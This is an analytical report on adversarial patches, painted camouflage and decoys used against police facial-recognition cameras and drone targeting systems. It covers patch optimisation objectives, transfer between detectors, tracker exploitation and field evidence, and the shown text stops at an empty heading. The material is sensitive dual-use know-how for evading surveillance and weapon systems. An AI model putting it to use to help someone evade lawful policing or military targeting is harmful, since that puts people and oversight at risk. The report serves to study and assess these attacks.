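# Adversarial patches, camouflage and decoys against surveillance and targeting systems in real operating conditions

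## What the systems do and the ways an input can deceive them

Police forces and armies increasingly connect their cameras to machine vision software, which finds people and vehicles in images, identifies or categorizes them, and follows them as they move. People who want to escape such systems, or to make their owners waste time and ammunition, have tried printed patterns, makeup, painted camouflage and dummy weapons. Unlike hacking and jamming, these physical inputs change what reaches the lens without altering the camera, the radio link or the code.

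Armies used paint and dummies to deceive human eyes long before computers. According to Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, researchers first reported in 2014 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term evasion attack for this kind of interference with a model already in service. The altered image, called an adversarial example, is close to the original but different enough to change the model's output. A truck with zebra stripes does not fit that definition well, because it looks very different from a plain green one, but it may cause the same kind of error.

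How well any of this works outdoors depends on everything that stands behind the lens.

### One image through a police camera

Before police switch on a camera mounted on a van, officers compile a watchlist, and software converts each face on it into a set of numbers. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes the next steps. The camera records people walking past, and software finds the faces in the video. This software is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each a confidence score. Each detected face is then converted into numbers and compared with the watchlist to produce a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold, an officer receives an alert. Only the matching of a detected face to stored faces is face recognition. Detection is a separate, earlier step, so makeup that defeats one may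 not affect the other.

Each step can fail. Glare, rain or another person's head can spoil the image, and under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) the software compares only faces whose image is good enough. The detector may draw no box around a face, so that face is never compared. The comparison may score a sought person too low or a stranger too high. Lowering the threshold for an alert catches more sought people but also produces more false alerts.

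Larger surveillance systems often add a tracker, a model that follows one chosen target from frame to frame, and sometimes a thermal camera. Both give the system another chance to detect someone it missed. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that a pattern that suppresses detection in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity later. Trackers also introduce their own error, the identity switch, in which one person's track becomes attached to someone else.

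In the South Wales system, an officer then compares the two images and, if they seem to match, may notify nearby colleagues, who can question, search or arrest the person. During one day's use in Cardiff in December 2017, the software produced ten possible matches. Two were wrong, and no officer intervened in one of those cases. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police gave more recent figures for London in The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). She said the system compared more than 3 million faces with a watchlist of about 17,000 people in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, all of which officers recognised as false. She also said no false alert had ever led to an arrest.

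Even when officers doubt a match, they can still act on it in ways that stop short of arrest. The High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) recounts how officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him with his brother. Although they doubted that he was the man on the list, they questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

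More important for anyone trying to hide, the reviewer sees only the alerts. When the software finds no match, it deletes the biometric data and, as the High Court describes, blurs the face in the images that officers view. Officers can therefore review a false match but not a missed one. Police cannot count misses in normal use, so British Transport Police estimate them by putting their own volunteers on a test watchlist, sending them past the camera and counting the alerts. London's figure of ten false alerts does not show how many wanted people walked by undetected, and it would be the same if one of them had done so in effective makeup.

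Officers in the street can notice strange makeup without any software, and the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* tells the public to expect plenty of officers around a camera. That may change slightly. In June 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the Metropolitan Police would put fixed cameras on lampposts across the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Officers would monitor them remotely, though still only while other officers were present.

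### One image through an attack drone

An attack drone's processing chain starts in much the same way. A camera films the ground, an object detector draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle, and a classifier assigns it a category, such as truck, tank or launcher. Often one model does both the detection and the classification. Haze, distance and the angle of view can degrade the image, and an unfamiliar shape or colour can cause errors in detection and classification.

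The larger difference is the stage at which a person acts. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes the Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses and that reportedly costs $6,000. Software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then flies into it without further steering. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. But the authorisation comes before the final approach, when a tracker presumably has to hold the target until impact. If the tracker slips onto a neighbouring object, nobody is there to correct it.

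Some systems select targets without a person. In January 2026, a small drone with onboard AI from the company Scaleout flew over a snowy Swedish test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by without intervening, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human. Ranking adds another point of failure, because a dummy that scores higher than the real vehicle beside it will draw the strike.

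That was a demonstration, but on July 6, 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, calls these the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from such a drone. An error here wastes a munition or kills someone, whereas an error in the police chain usually means some unpleasant minutes for a passer-by or a missed suspect.

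### Three aims and three objects

A deceptive input can have one of three aims. It can hide a real object or person, so that the detector draws no box. It can make the object or person pass for something or someone else, so that the detector draws a box but the system assigns the wrong label or name. This includes a face that the software detects but fails to match, because its owner passes for someone who is not on the watchlist. Or the input can create a false target, so that the system detects something that does not exist.

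Consider a printed patch on a shirt, a striped truck and a plywood missile launcher.

The shirt carries an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err, most often by missing the wearer. The patch is an optimised input, meaning one found by running a calculation against a model. In the general scheme that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a program places a trial pattern on a set of images and varies brightness, size and blur to imitate a real camera. It then measures how well the model performs, adjusts the pattern to make the model perform worse, and repeats the process until the pattern stops improving.

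The striped truck is an improvised input, since as far as anyone can tell, the painter did not use a model to compute the pattern. The painter may want a system to miss the truck or to classify it as something other than a military vehicle. The aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that such paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images in the model's training data. He thinks dazzle paint may be more effective than many people realise. Nguyen and colleagues judge that masks, scarves and makeup designed by human intuition usually work only on simple detection and recognition software and fail against the best. They could both be right, because Nguyen and colleagues are assessing software used on people, while Humphreys is discussing software used to find vehicles.

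The plywood launcher is a decoy, a false target that its makers want the enemy to detect and act on. It is also improvised, but it differs from the shirt and the truck because a detector that labels a good dummy "launcher" has not malfunctioned. The detector was trained to recognize a launcher's shape and did so, and only someone who knows about the plywood would call the result an error. The decoy therefore doesn't depend on a weakness peculiar to neural networks. It has to look like a launcher, probably to people as well as to the detector.

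### What the maker knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, as when a researcher downloads a public detector and computes a patch against it. A protester facing a police camera whose software she has never seen lacks that knowledge, so her attack is black-box. Black-box attackers in published experiments can often submit images to the model and see the scores, which a passer-by cannot do. Most of the people whose chances this report assesses are weak actors, meaning that they lack a state's money and laboratories and have no access to the system's model.

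War complicates this, because each side can recover the other's weapons. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone, with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. The code may not amount to the complete model, but it brings the Ukrainian state closer to white-box knowledge. Protesters don't get a similar chance to take apart a police camera.

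Attackers without access to the target model depend on transfer, which is whether an input still works on another model or once it is made into a physical object. A patch computed against a public detector transfers if it also hides its wearer from a commercial one. A survey by Nguyen and colleagues cites a 2016 experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that an image classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. The survey treats transfer between models as the reason black-box attacks are a real threat. It also lists what weakens the effect: printers lose fine detail, bodies bend and turn, and a surveillance system may film the same person with several cameras under different light.

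### Deceiving a model, a system or a person

A model-level success changes the detector's output, as when a shirt makes the detector miss its wearer in most of a set of test photographs. This does not guarantee a system-level success, which changes what the whole system finally does, as when the wearer crosses a station past several cameras and no alert reaches an officer. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that tests on single frames cannot settle how robust a surveillance system is, because robustness also depends on tracking, on thermal sensors and on whether anyone could plausibly wear the item.

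An input deceives a model if it makes the model output an error, and a person if it makes them believe something false. Either can happen without the other. Stripes on a truck can deceive a model, but Humphreys says a human easily sees through them. On the Ukrainian front in January 2025, Édouard Maurin deceived soldiers with a radio call that involved no classifier. He pretended to speak from a trench when it was unclear which side held it, and the Russian soldiers who were there gave themselves away by coming out to check.

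Whether the deceiver must fool the model, a person or both depends on which of the three aims he has and on how people use the software. If people review only what the software flags, an input that hides something may only need to fool the model, because the reviewer never sees the image. A false target has to fool the model and then the reviewer. If an operator picks targets from the video by eye, the model may not matter at all.

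Much of the evidence from the field does not separate these cases. When footage shows a drone hitting a plywood launcher, the detector, the operator, or both may have been deceived. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that military deception should now target the automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the enemy commander. He founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he acknowledges that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

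### The question about bribery

A machine enforcer is a surveillance or weapon system that does work once done by a guard, police officer or soldier. People without power have sometimes been able to bribe human enforcers to look away. Could a patch or decoy give them similar relief from a machine, which they cannot bribe?

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can explain why a model errs and when an error should carry over to another model, but it cannot provide the failure rate of a particular camera on a wet evening. Controlled experiments come closer because the researcher can film the same person with and without the patch and attribute the difference to the patch. However, the researcher also chooses the model, the distance and the light, and often leaves out the tracker and the operator.

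Trials on working products test the software customers use, usually under black-box conditions. But an outside tester may not know the product's settings, and the vendor can change the model a month later. A result on a phone or consumer camera is also weak evidence of what would happen in a police deployment with officers present.

Observing protests can establish what people wore and what happened to them afterwards, but it may not show whether face paint defeated face recognition. If the police never contact a marcher who wore face paint, the paint may have worked, or the police may have had no face recognition running that day or no interest in her. Even the police may be unable to tell which, because a missed match leaves no trace.

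The war in Ukraine involves real weapons and opponents with strong reasons to find out what works, which laboratory tests lack. When an army paints its trucks, that is good evidence that someone there expects the paint to help, but much weaker evidence that it does. Those who could measure the effect have reason not to disclose it. When RFE/RL asked about the new camouflage, the Brave1 spokesman said that his side was continuously adapting to it and that he had "no comment on the specifics".

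## Theory: why deceptive patterns work and why they may fail outdoors

Computing a patch is much like training a detector. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until the model labels a set of images correctly. To compute a patch, the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels instead, which doesn't require anyone to know why the detector recognises a person.

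### What the program minimises

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out to hide people from YOLOv2, a public detector that lays a grid over the image and proposes several boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, the model's estimate that the box contains an object of any kind, and class scores for what the object might be. The program looks for the patch P with the lowest value of

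L(P) = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

The first term, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image. Minimising the average instead could leave one box with a high score, which is enough to reveal the wearer.

L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It is the sum of each patch pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour. L_tv penalises roughness by adding up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckled patches score higher than smooth ones. Fine speckle is the first detail lost when a printer and then a distant camera blur the pattern. Researchers choose the weights α and β by trial to set how much hiding power the program can trade for a patch that survives printing.

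Some smoothness makes a patch more effective even before anyone prints it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the same three terms against a detector of vehicles seen from above. Their patch lowered objectness scores by about a third without the smoothness penalty and by about 80% with a moderate one. A very heavy penalty left the patch almost uniform in colour, and the reduction fell to 47%.

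Thys and colleagues also tried including the score for the class "person" in the optimisation target. One of the resulting patches resembled a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They point out that such a patch is less likely to work on a model that never learned the class "teddy bear". Lowering objectness alone worked best. On test photographs with the patch pasted in, the detector found 26% of the people it had found without a patch, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. The noise patch went through the same process, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

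To improve the patch, the program calculates how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. This is a white-box calculation because it works backwards through the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can run it on another model and hope that the resulting patch transfers to the target.

### Averaging over simulated conditions

A pattern that fools a model in one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. The standard remedy comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who called it expectation over transformation. At each step the program draws random changes of angle, size, lighting and camera noise, applies them to the pattern, and improves the average result. For a hiding patch, that means replacing L_obj with

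E [ L_obj(t(P)) ], with t drawn from T

Here t is one simulated change, T is the range of changes the program draws from, and E is the average over them. Athalye and colleagues worked with a classifier and whole objects. They printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern computed to make the classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in two.

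The method doesn't guarantee that a pattern will work under conditions outside T. Widening T generally requires a stronger pattern, and for some ranges no pattern works. For example, no pattern would survive a transformation that could replace every pixel with a random value. A visible patch can use any printable colour, so its strength is limited mainly by the area it can cover.

Woo and Lee widened the range by adding simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light. A patch for a car roof then lowered objectness by 54% instead of 73%, and it also did worse on test images with simulated weather. They conclude that training on weather did not help. Their figures for overall detection accuracy point slightly the other way, so it is unclear how much the wider range weakened the patch.

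Simulations also leave out some real conditions. Thys and colleagues' program always pasted the patch at the centre of the person, and their patch tended to fail when it was off-centre. Woo and Lee's best patches in simulation were strips on the ground around the car, but in the outdoor results they report, patches on the roof generally did better. A strip on the ground loses its alignment with the car when the view shifts, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. A patch may therefore fail on a real street because conditions there lie outside T, even if the model is no more robust than the one in the laboratory.

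### Why a pattern may fool a second model

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of transfer. It defines a feature as any number f(x) that a model can compute from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so it tends to indicate the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. Many features predict the label well on ordinary images but are not robust, because a small change reverses them. People cannot see these features, but models use them because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

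To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed images very slightly so that a model assigned each one a wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. The images looked mislabelled to people, but a new model trained on them classified unaltered images well. The slight changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes. Two models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up similar fragile features, and a pattern that reverses those features will fool both.

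Some errors have no such basis. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. There is no reason to expect those examples to work on other classifiers. A patch-maker cannot easily tell which kind of error the program has found, because both kinds lower the score on the model being used.

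In more recent experiments, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on what the target had in common with the model used to design the attack. For one type of attack, a shared backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features) mattered more, and for another, shared pretraining and training data did. If a camera company starts from a public pretrained model, as many developers do, an outsider who downloads that model may have a useful part of the product. According to the same paper, a pattern may fail to transfer only because the two models were a poor match, so the target could still be vulnerable.

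Hardening one model can make attacks on other models more effective. In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered images with the correct labels so that it learns to resist them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that patterns computed against such models transfer better to other models, apparently because hardened models rely more on the object itself than on local texture or background, and other models use the object too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that hardened classifiers shared sensitive regions of the image even when their designs differed, while ordinary classifiers shared almost none. The result for ordinary classifiers fits poorly with Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which such models should have a good deal in common.

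All of this work concerns classifiers and, in most cases, changes too small to see. Patches used against detectors are large and obvious, so the theory is partly borrowed from a different problem. Still, the success of a patch on a new detector shows a similar dependence on how closely the models are related. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a patch computed against YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on the older YOLOv2. Patches computed against YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then examines each one. Another comparison in the same paper lists a 79% success rate for a YOLOv2 patch on Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with that range. Transfer also depended on direction. Patches computed against a third design, D-DETR, succeeded on YOLO models about 74% of the time, while YOLO patches did worse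 on D-DETR, sometimes much worse.

Other papers report better transfer between detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches computed against two detectors at once also degraded detectors not used to compute them. Better methods probably do widen transfer. But research detectors tend to share training data, and all eight in Huang and colleagues' experiments were trained on the same public image collection. A military detector trained on its owner's drone footage has less in common with any detector an outsider can download.

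### Patterns that nobody computed

Stripes, tyres and wire cages aren't designed against a particular model, so the question of whether they transfer to other models hardly arises. They make an object look unlike the training data, and training leaves the model's response to such inputs more or less to chance. A detector may therefore still find a striped truck and label it correctly. Unlike a computed patch, which is optimised to lower the detector's score, an improvised pattern is made without any process that steers it towards a lower score.

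Control patches in experiments show roughly how much a pattern achieves without computation. On pedestrians, white, grey and random patches did little, succeeding at most about 17% of the time in Huang and colleagues' main comparison. The effect was much larger on vehicles seen from above. Woo and Lee's random roof patch cut detection accuracy from 56% to 20%, and their computed patches cut it to about 5%. Almost any pattern may reduce detection here because a car is small in an aerial image and a roof patch covers much of it. This gives some support to Todd Humphreys's good opinion of dazzle paint, although these were digital tests of a single detector and used a random patch rather than a paint scheme.

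It is unclear whether detectors rely mainly on texture or shape. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Geirhos and others that found image models biased towards texture, and a recent study by Burgert and others that found them relying mostly on local shape. Paint should work well if texture matters most, but if shape does, a cage or a heap of branches that breaks up the outline should work better than stripes.

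Whichever it is, the gap closes once the system's owner collects enough pictures of striped trucks and trains the system on them. The stripes could even help the system tell these trucks from civilian ones, few of which have stripes.

### One image and many

Every success rate so far describes single images, but a camera takes many. Suppose a system takes 20 images of someone and keeps any detection it makes. A patch that works in 90% of images keeps the wearer hidden only if it works in all 20. If the results are independent from image to image, the chance of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A false target that fools the same system in only 10% of images needs to succeed just once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

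Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) give general formulas in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. If f₁, f₂, … are the success rates at successive moments, hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … and a false target with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · …. They prove that the second probability is never lower than the first when both attacks have the same rate at each moment. They also show that an average success rate can be badly misleading. A pattern that never works on the far half of the approach and always works on the near half averages 50%, but used for hiding it would always fail, and used as a false target it would always succeed.

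Both formulas multiply the rates as though the moments were independent, and neighbouring video frames plainly are not. They show almost the same view in almost the same light. Correlation of this kind helps the person hiding and hurts the false target:

| How the 20 moments are related | Hiding lasts throughout | False target appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four independent groups of five, each succeeding or failing together | 66% | 34% |
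| All succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the patch works all day on nine days out of ten and not at all on the tenth, perhaps because of the light. Failures may instead depend on the viewing angle. If the same 90% patch works from everywhere except behind, and everyone who crosses the square shows the camera their back for two of the 20 moments, hiding fails on every crossing. Several of Huang and colleagues' patches had success rates near zero from some rear angles. A single percentage doesn't show how the failures are distributed, which matters more than whether the rate is 80% or 90%.

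Systems also differ in whether they retain past detections. Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a traffic sign in memory long after it was out of view. A police alert is somewhat similar, because an officer who has received a match still has it if the software misses the same face a second later. But the single-moment figures, 90% and 10%, are the right ones for a detector that treats each frame separately and triggers an action based on the current frame.

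Most trackers fall between the two. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement in driving systems. With commonly recommended settings at 30 frames a second, the tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it for 60 frames in a row, and starts following a new one only after 6 detections in a row. To make the system lose someone it already follows, a patch must therefore fool the detector for two seconds without a break. Even if the patch worked on 98% of frames, and each frame were independent, it would succeed for all of a given run of 60 only about 30% of the time.

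Under the rule for new objects, one false detection is no longer enough. A pattern with an independent 10% chance of triggering a false detection in each frame has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in six given frames. A solid dummy avoids this problem because its detections are correlated across frames. A detector that recognises a plywood launcher in one frame will very probably recognise it in the next five.

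An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory. In digital tests on driving video, Jia and colleagues shifted the detector's box slightly instead of erasing it, so that the tracker inferred a false direction of travel and lost the real vehicle. Altering three frames was nearly always enough, while erasing the box for three frames worked at most about a quarter of the time. Some trackers do not use the detector once they have a target. Huang and colleagues' patch barely affected one that compares each frame with a stored picture of the target. If an attack drone uses a tracker of that type for its final approach, a patch computed against the detector can help only before the operator or the software has chosen the target.

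### What this predicts for the field

Decoys should stay effective longer than disguises because a good dummy launcher does not depend on a flaw in the model. It should work on models its makers have never seen and keep working when the enemy changes models. To train a detector to ignore dummies without also missing real launchers, the enemy needs another cue that separates the two, such as engine heat or movement. A disguise depends on a quirk or gap that the next round of training may remove, and against a system with memory it has to work at every moment. Decoys could lose much of their advantage, though, where people check detections carefully. This prediction would be wrong if paint schemes kept working through successive updates of the enemy's drones while the drones learned to ignore dummies.

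Access to the target model should matter a great deal for computed patches and very little for paint or plywood. This favours armies that can recover enemy software. A protester in a patterned shirt has to rely on transfer, where a pattern optimised against one model also fools another, and this should work best if the police supplier built on a public model. Weak actors should therefore get more from props and decoys than from optimised patterns, even though optimised patterns have better laboratory results.

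## Experiments on detectors of people and vehicles

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed their patch on cardboard, had people hold it in front of their bodies, and reported that it hid them from the detector quite well. They added that security systems using similar detectors might be vulnerable. But their percentages came from photographs into which a program had pasted the patch. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues could not establish who had taken part in the physical test or how the researchers had controlled it.

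Later teams have compared their own patches with the 2019 patch, but their results for it differ widely. A common measure is average precision, which reflects both how many of the people in a set of images a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2019 patch cut average precision to 25%, counting the detector's output on unpatched images as 100%. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, which used the same detector and the same collection of photographs, the figure is under 6%. Differences in the size and placement of the patch may explain the gap. Either way, a ten-point lead over the 2019 patch in a team's own test is weak evidence that its new patch is better.

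### Cars filmed from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches outdoors and measured the results. They trained YOLOv3, a public detector, to find cars in overhead images and computed patches with full access to it. Then they filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Some patches lay on the car's roof, and others were strips on the ground around the car, which a driver could park inside.

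The outdoor results in Woo and Lee's paper almost certainly come from the experiment by Du and colleagues, which is at least five years old, and so do not independently confirm it. Woo and Lee describe the same two sites and report the same frame totals, 5,225 from the street and 2,126 from the car park. Their table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven scores are identical. Woo and Lee did add new tests on screen.

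In those tests, the strips on the ground worked better than the roof patch, lowering the detector's objectness scores by 85.51% compared with 72.59%. Du and colleagues had found much the same with their own patches. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. The table below gives each car's average objectness score with the patch as a share of its average score without one, so a lower figure means a more effective patch.

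| Car | Roof patch, street | Ground strips, street | Roof patch, car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.25 in sun, 0.26 in shade, 0.34 moving | 0.43 in sun | 0.51 in sun |
| White | 0.29 in sun, 0.20 in shade, 0.29 moving | 0.75 in sun | 0.75 in sun |
| Blue | not filmed | not filmed | 0.21 in shade |

On the street, the roof patch lowered the detector's score by 66% to 80%, depending on the car and the conditions. In the car park, it lowered the score by about half on the grey car and only a quarter on the white one. These results don't establish that sunlight weakened the patch in the car park. The best result there came from a blue car in the shade, but that car already scored lower than the others without a patch and was never filmed in sunlight. Sun and shade also made little difference on the street, and the height, camera and pattern differed between the two sites. Du and colleagues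 did not test every combination because such work is expensive and needs aviation approval.

A patch hides a car only if it lowers the car's score below the threshold at which the detector draws a box. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, and the unpatched cars in their examples scored above 0.9. Three quarters of that is still about 0.7, so the detector would usually have found the white car in the car park but missed it on the street.

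The patches also had an advantage few real users would have, because the team computed each one from hundreds of images of the street or car park where it then tested the print. Someone hiding from an unfamiliar drone would need overhead pictures of the right place, taken with a similar camera, as well as the detection model.

### What a random pattern achieves

Any sheet of paper with a busy pattern might have worked as well on the roof, but this is unknown for outdoor conditions because nobody filmed a random pattern there.

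On screen, Woo and Lee's random roof pattern cut average precision, this time measured against the cars actually present, from 56.22% to 20.01%. The optimised patch cut it to 5.98%, so the random pattern alone achieved 72% of the optimised patch's reduction. The random pattern reduced objectness by 29% and the optimised patch by 73%, so by this measure the random pattern achieved about 40% of the effect. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, not mere covering, caused most of the drop. For the roof patch, that is true of the objectness scores but not of the detections, which are what a system's owner acts on.

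How well a random pattern works compared with an optimised one also depends on where it is placed. With strips on only two sides of the car, a random pattern lowered average precision to 39.65% and the optimised one lowered it to 10.85%, so most of the drop came from optimisation. Du and colleagues also found that results varied by site, with a random roof patch reducing objectness by 29% in images of the street and by 51% in images of the car park.

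Average precision also makes the reversal between the on-screen and outdoor results less clear-cut. By that measure, where lower is better for the attacker, the roof patch was already slightly ahead on screen, at 5.98% against 7.46% for the strips all round the car. A tester who had looked at average precision first might have predicted that the roof patch would do better outdoors.

This detector was fairly weak to begin with. With no patch present, simulated rain, snow, fog and lighting changes cut its average precision from 56% to 34%. Any patch, even a random one, looks effective against a fragile detector, and an army's detector may be more robust.

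Random patterns do much less against detectors of people. In tests by Bagley and colleagues, a patch of random noise left average precision at 92%, while their best optimised patch reduced it to 16%, so nearly all of the effect came from optimising the pattern. Simply covering the chest achieves little because the head, legs and outline stay visible.

### People a few metres away

Most physical tests on people are hard to compare because the wearer's pose, the light and the position of the patch change between takes. Bagley and colleagues removed most of that variation by using six life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and showing each patch on a screen in front of the cut-outs. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below, and repeated each test with a blank screen and with random noise.

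The team had designed its patches to keep working as their apparent size changed, and they did better than the 2019 patch at most distances and angles. The effect tended to fade as the camera moved away. The detector's score also jumped suddenly at some distances, which the team attributed to the light and to losses inside the camera. Patches sometimes worked even at steep angles, where the screen looked narrow and distorted.

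The team then filmed real people who turned, moved to one side or stretched out their limbs. The patches failed to hide them in most of the shifted and rotated positions.

Results on unfamiliar detectors were worse still. In digital tests, the best patch left average precision at 71% on Faster R-CNN and 78% on the largest version of YOLOv5. Random noise left it at 95% and 88%, so optimising the patch lowered precision on YOLOv5 by about ten more points. Bagley and colleagues repeated the black-box tests physically and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Other teams may have had similar failures and not reported them, since an unsuccessful attack may be impossible to publish, as Albert and colleagues point out.

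*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports high success across distances and angles, but the tests covered only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight ahead and at 30 degrees to either side. Volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square, and the researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, or 180 in all. They plotted the success rates on a chart without stating them in the text, and described performance at 30 degrees as acceptable. They treated 1.5 metres as a typical far range for surveillance, though cameras on police vans and lampposts are rarely that close to pedestrians.

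Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one in seven. That calculation assumes the trials were independent, which repeated shots of the same volunteer in the same corridor may not be.

The results of the two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. A patch can work well at arm's length on someone facing the camera, but it often fails on someone several metres away who is moving normally. Someone crossing a station concourse passes through many of the positions in which Bagley and colleagues' patches failed, and being detected in one of them is enough if the system keeps any detection it makes.

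### Night cameras and thermal cameras

After dark, many surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, supplied by their own lamps. Dyed clothing loses most of its colour and texture in this light, so a pattern printed in ordinary ink may largely disappear. Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, therefore designed patterns for near-infrared cameras. In their main test they photographed one person from all sides at 3, 4 and 5 metres and ran the images through YOLOv5.

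The optimised pattern hid the wearer in 88% of cases on average, compared with 32% for a plain white pattern. Success rose from 76% at 3 metres to 96% at 5 metres, partly because the head, hands and feet are easier to see close up. These are some of the best physical results for hiding a person, and they include a proper comparison, but they come from one detector and very few wearers.

The same detector was harder to fool in simulation, where the best pattern succeeded only 56% of the time. This may be because the simulation covered 428 computer-generated bodies in different poses, far more variety than the photographs had. If so, the higher physical figure reflects the narrowness of the physical test more than the strength of the pattern.

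Niu and colleagues also retrained the detector on night images, which made it easier to fool. Random patterns succeeded 13% of the time against the standard version and 80% of the time against the retrained one, where the optimised pattern reached 94%. The retraining footage showed only 13 people, all in the textureless clothing typical of this light, and the detector seems to have learned to recognise little else. A security company that adapts a public detector to its own cameras with too little footage could weaken it in the same way without noticing.

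The researchers used a black-box search to find patterns, but they had their own copy of the detector and could submit as many simulated images as they liked.

Adding a thermal camera should make it harder for people to hide, because their clothing must defeat two sensors that respond to different things. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a single garment in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*. Several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The garment looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches it on, and the pattern takes up to 50 seconds to appear fully.

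On screen, their patterns hid between 38% and 54% of people from four detectors working in visible light, and between 80% and 89% from detectors working in infrared. Suppose a system accepts a detection from either camera, and a pattern succeeds 50% of the time in visible light and 85% of the time in infrared. If the two outcomes are independent, the pattern hides its wearer from both cameras about 43% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the visible and infrared figures come from different image sets, but it shows how a second sensor can lower a pattern's success rate.

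The abstract reports a success rate above 80% "across diverse real-world surveillance environments". The evidence for this is pictures and videos of people in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street, with no success rate for each setting and no number of wearers. In these pictures, the clothing works up to 30 metres away and within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, it still works against the infrared detector, but the visible pattern becomes too small and blurred to work. Thirty metres is much farther than Bagley and colleagues tested, and the result would matter a great deal if it held up. A count of frames with and without a detection would have settled this.

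### Where simulation goes wrong

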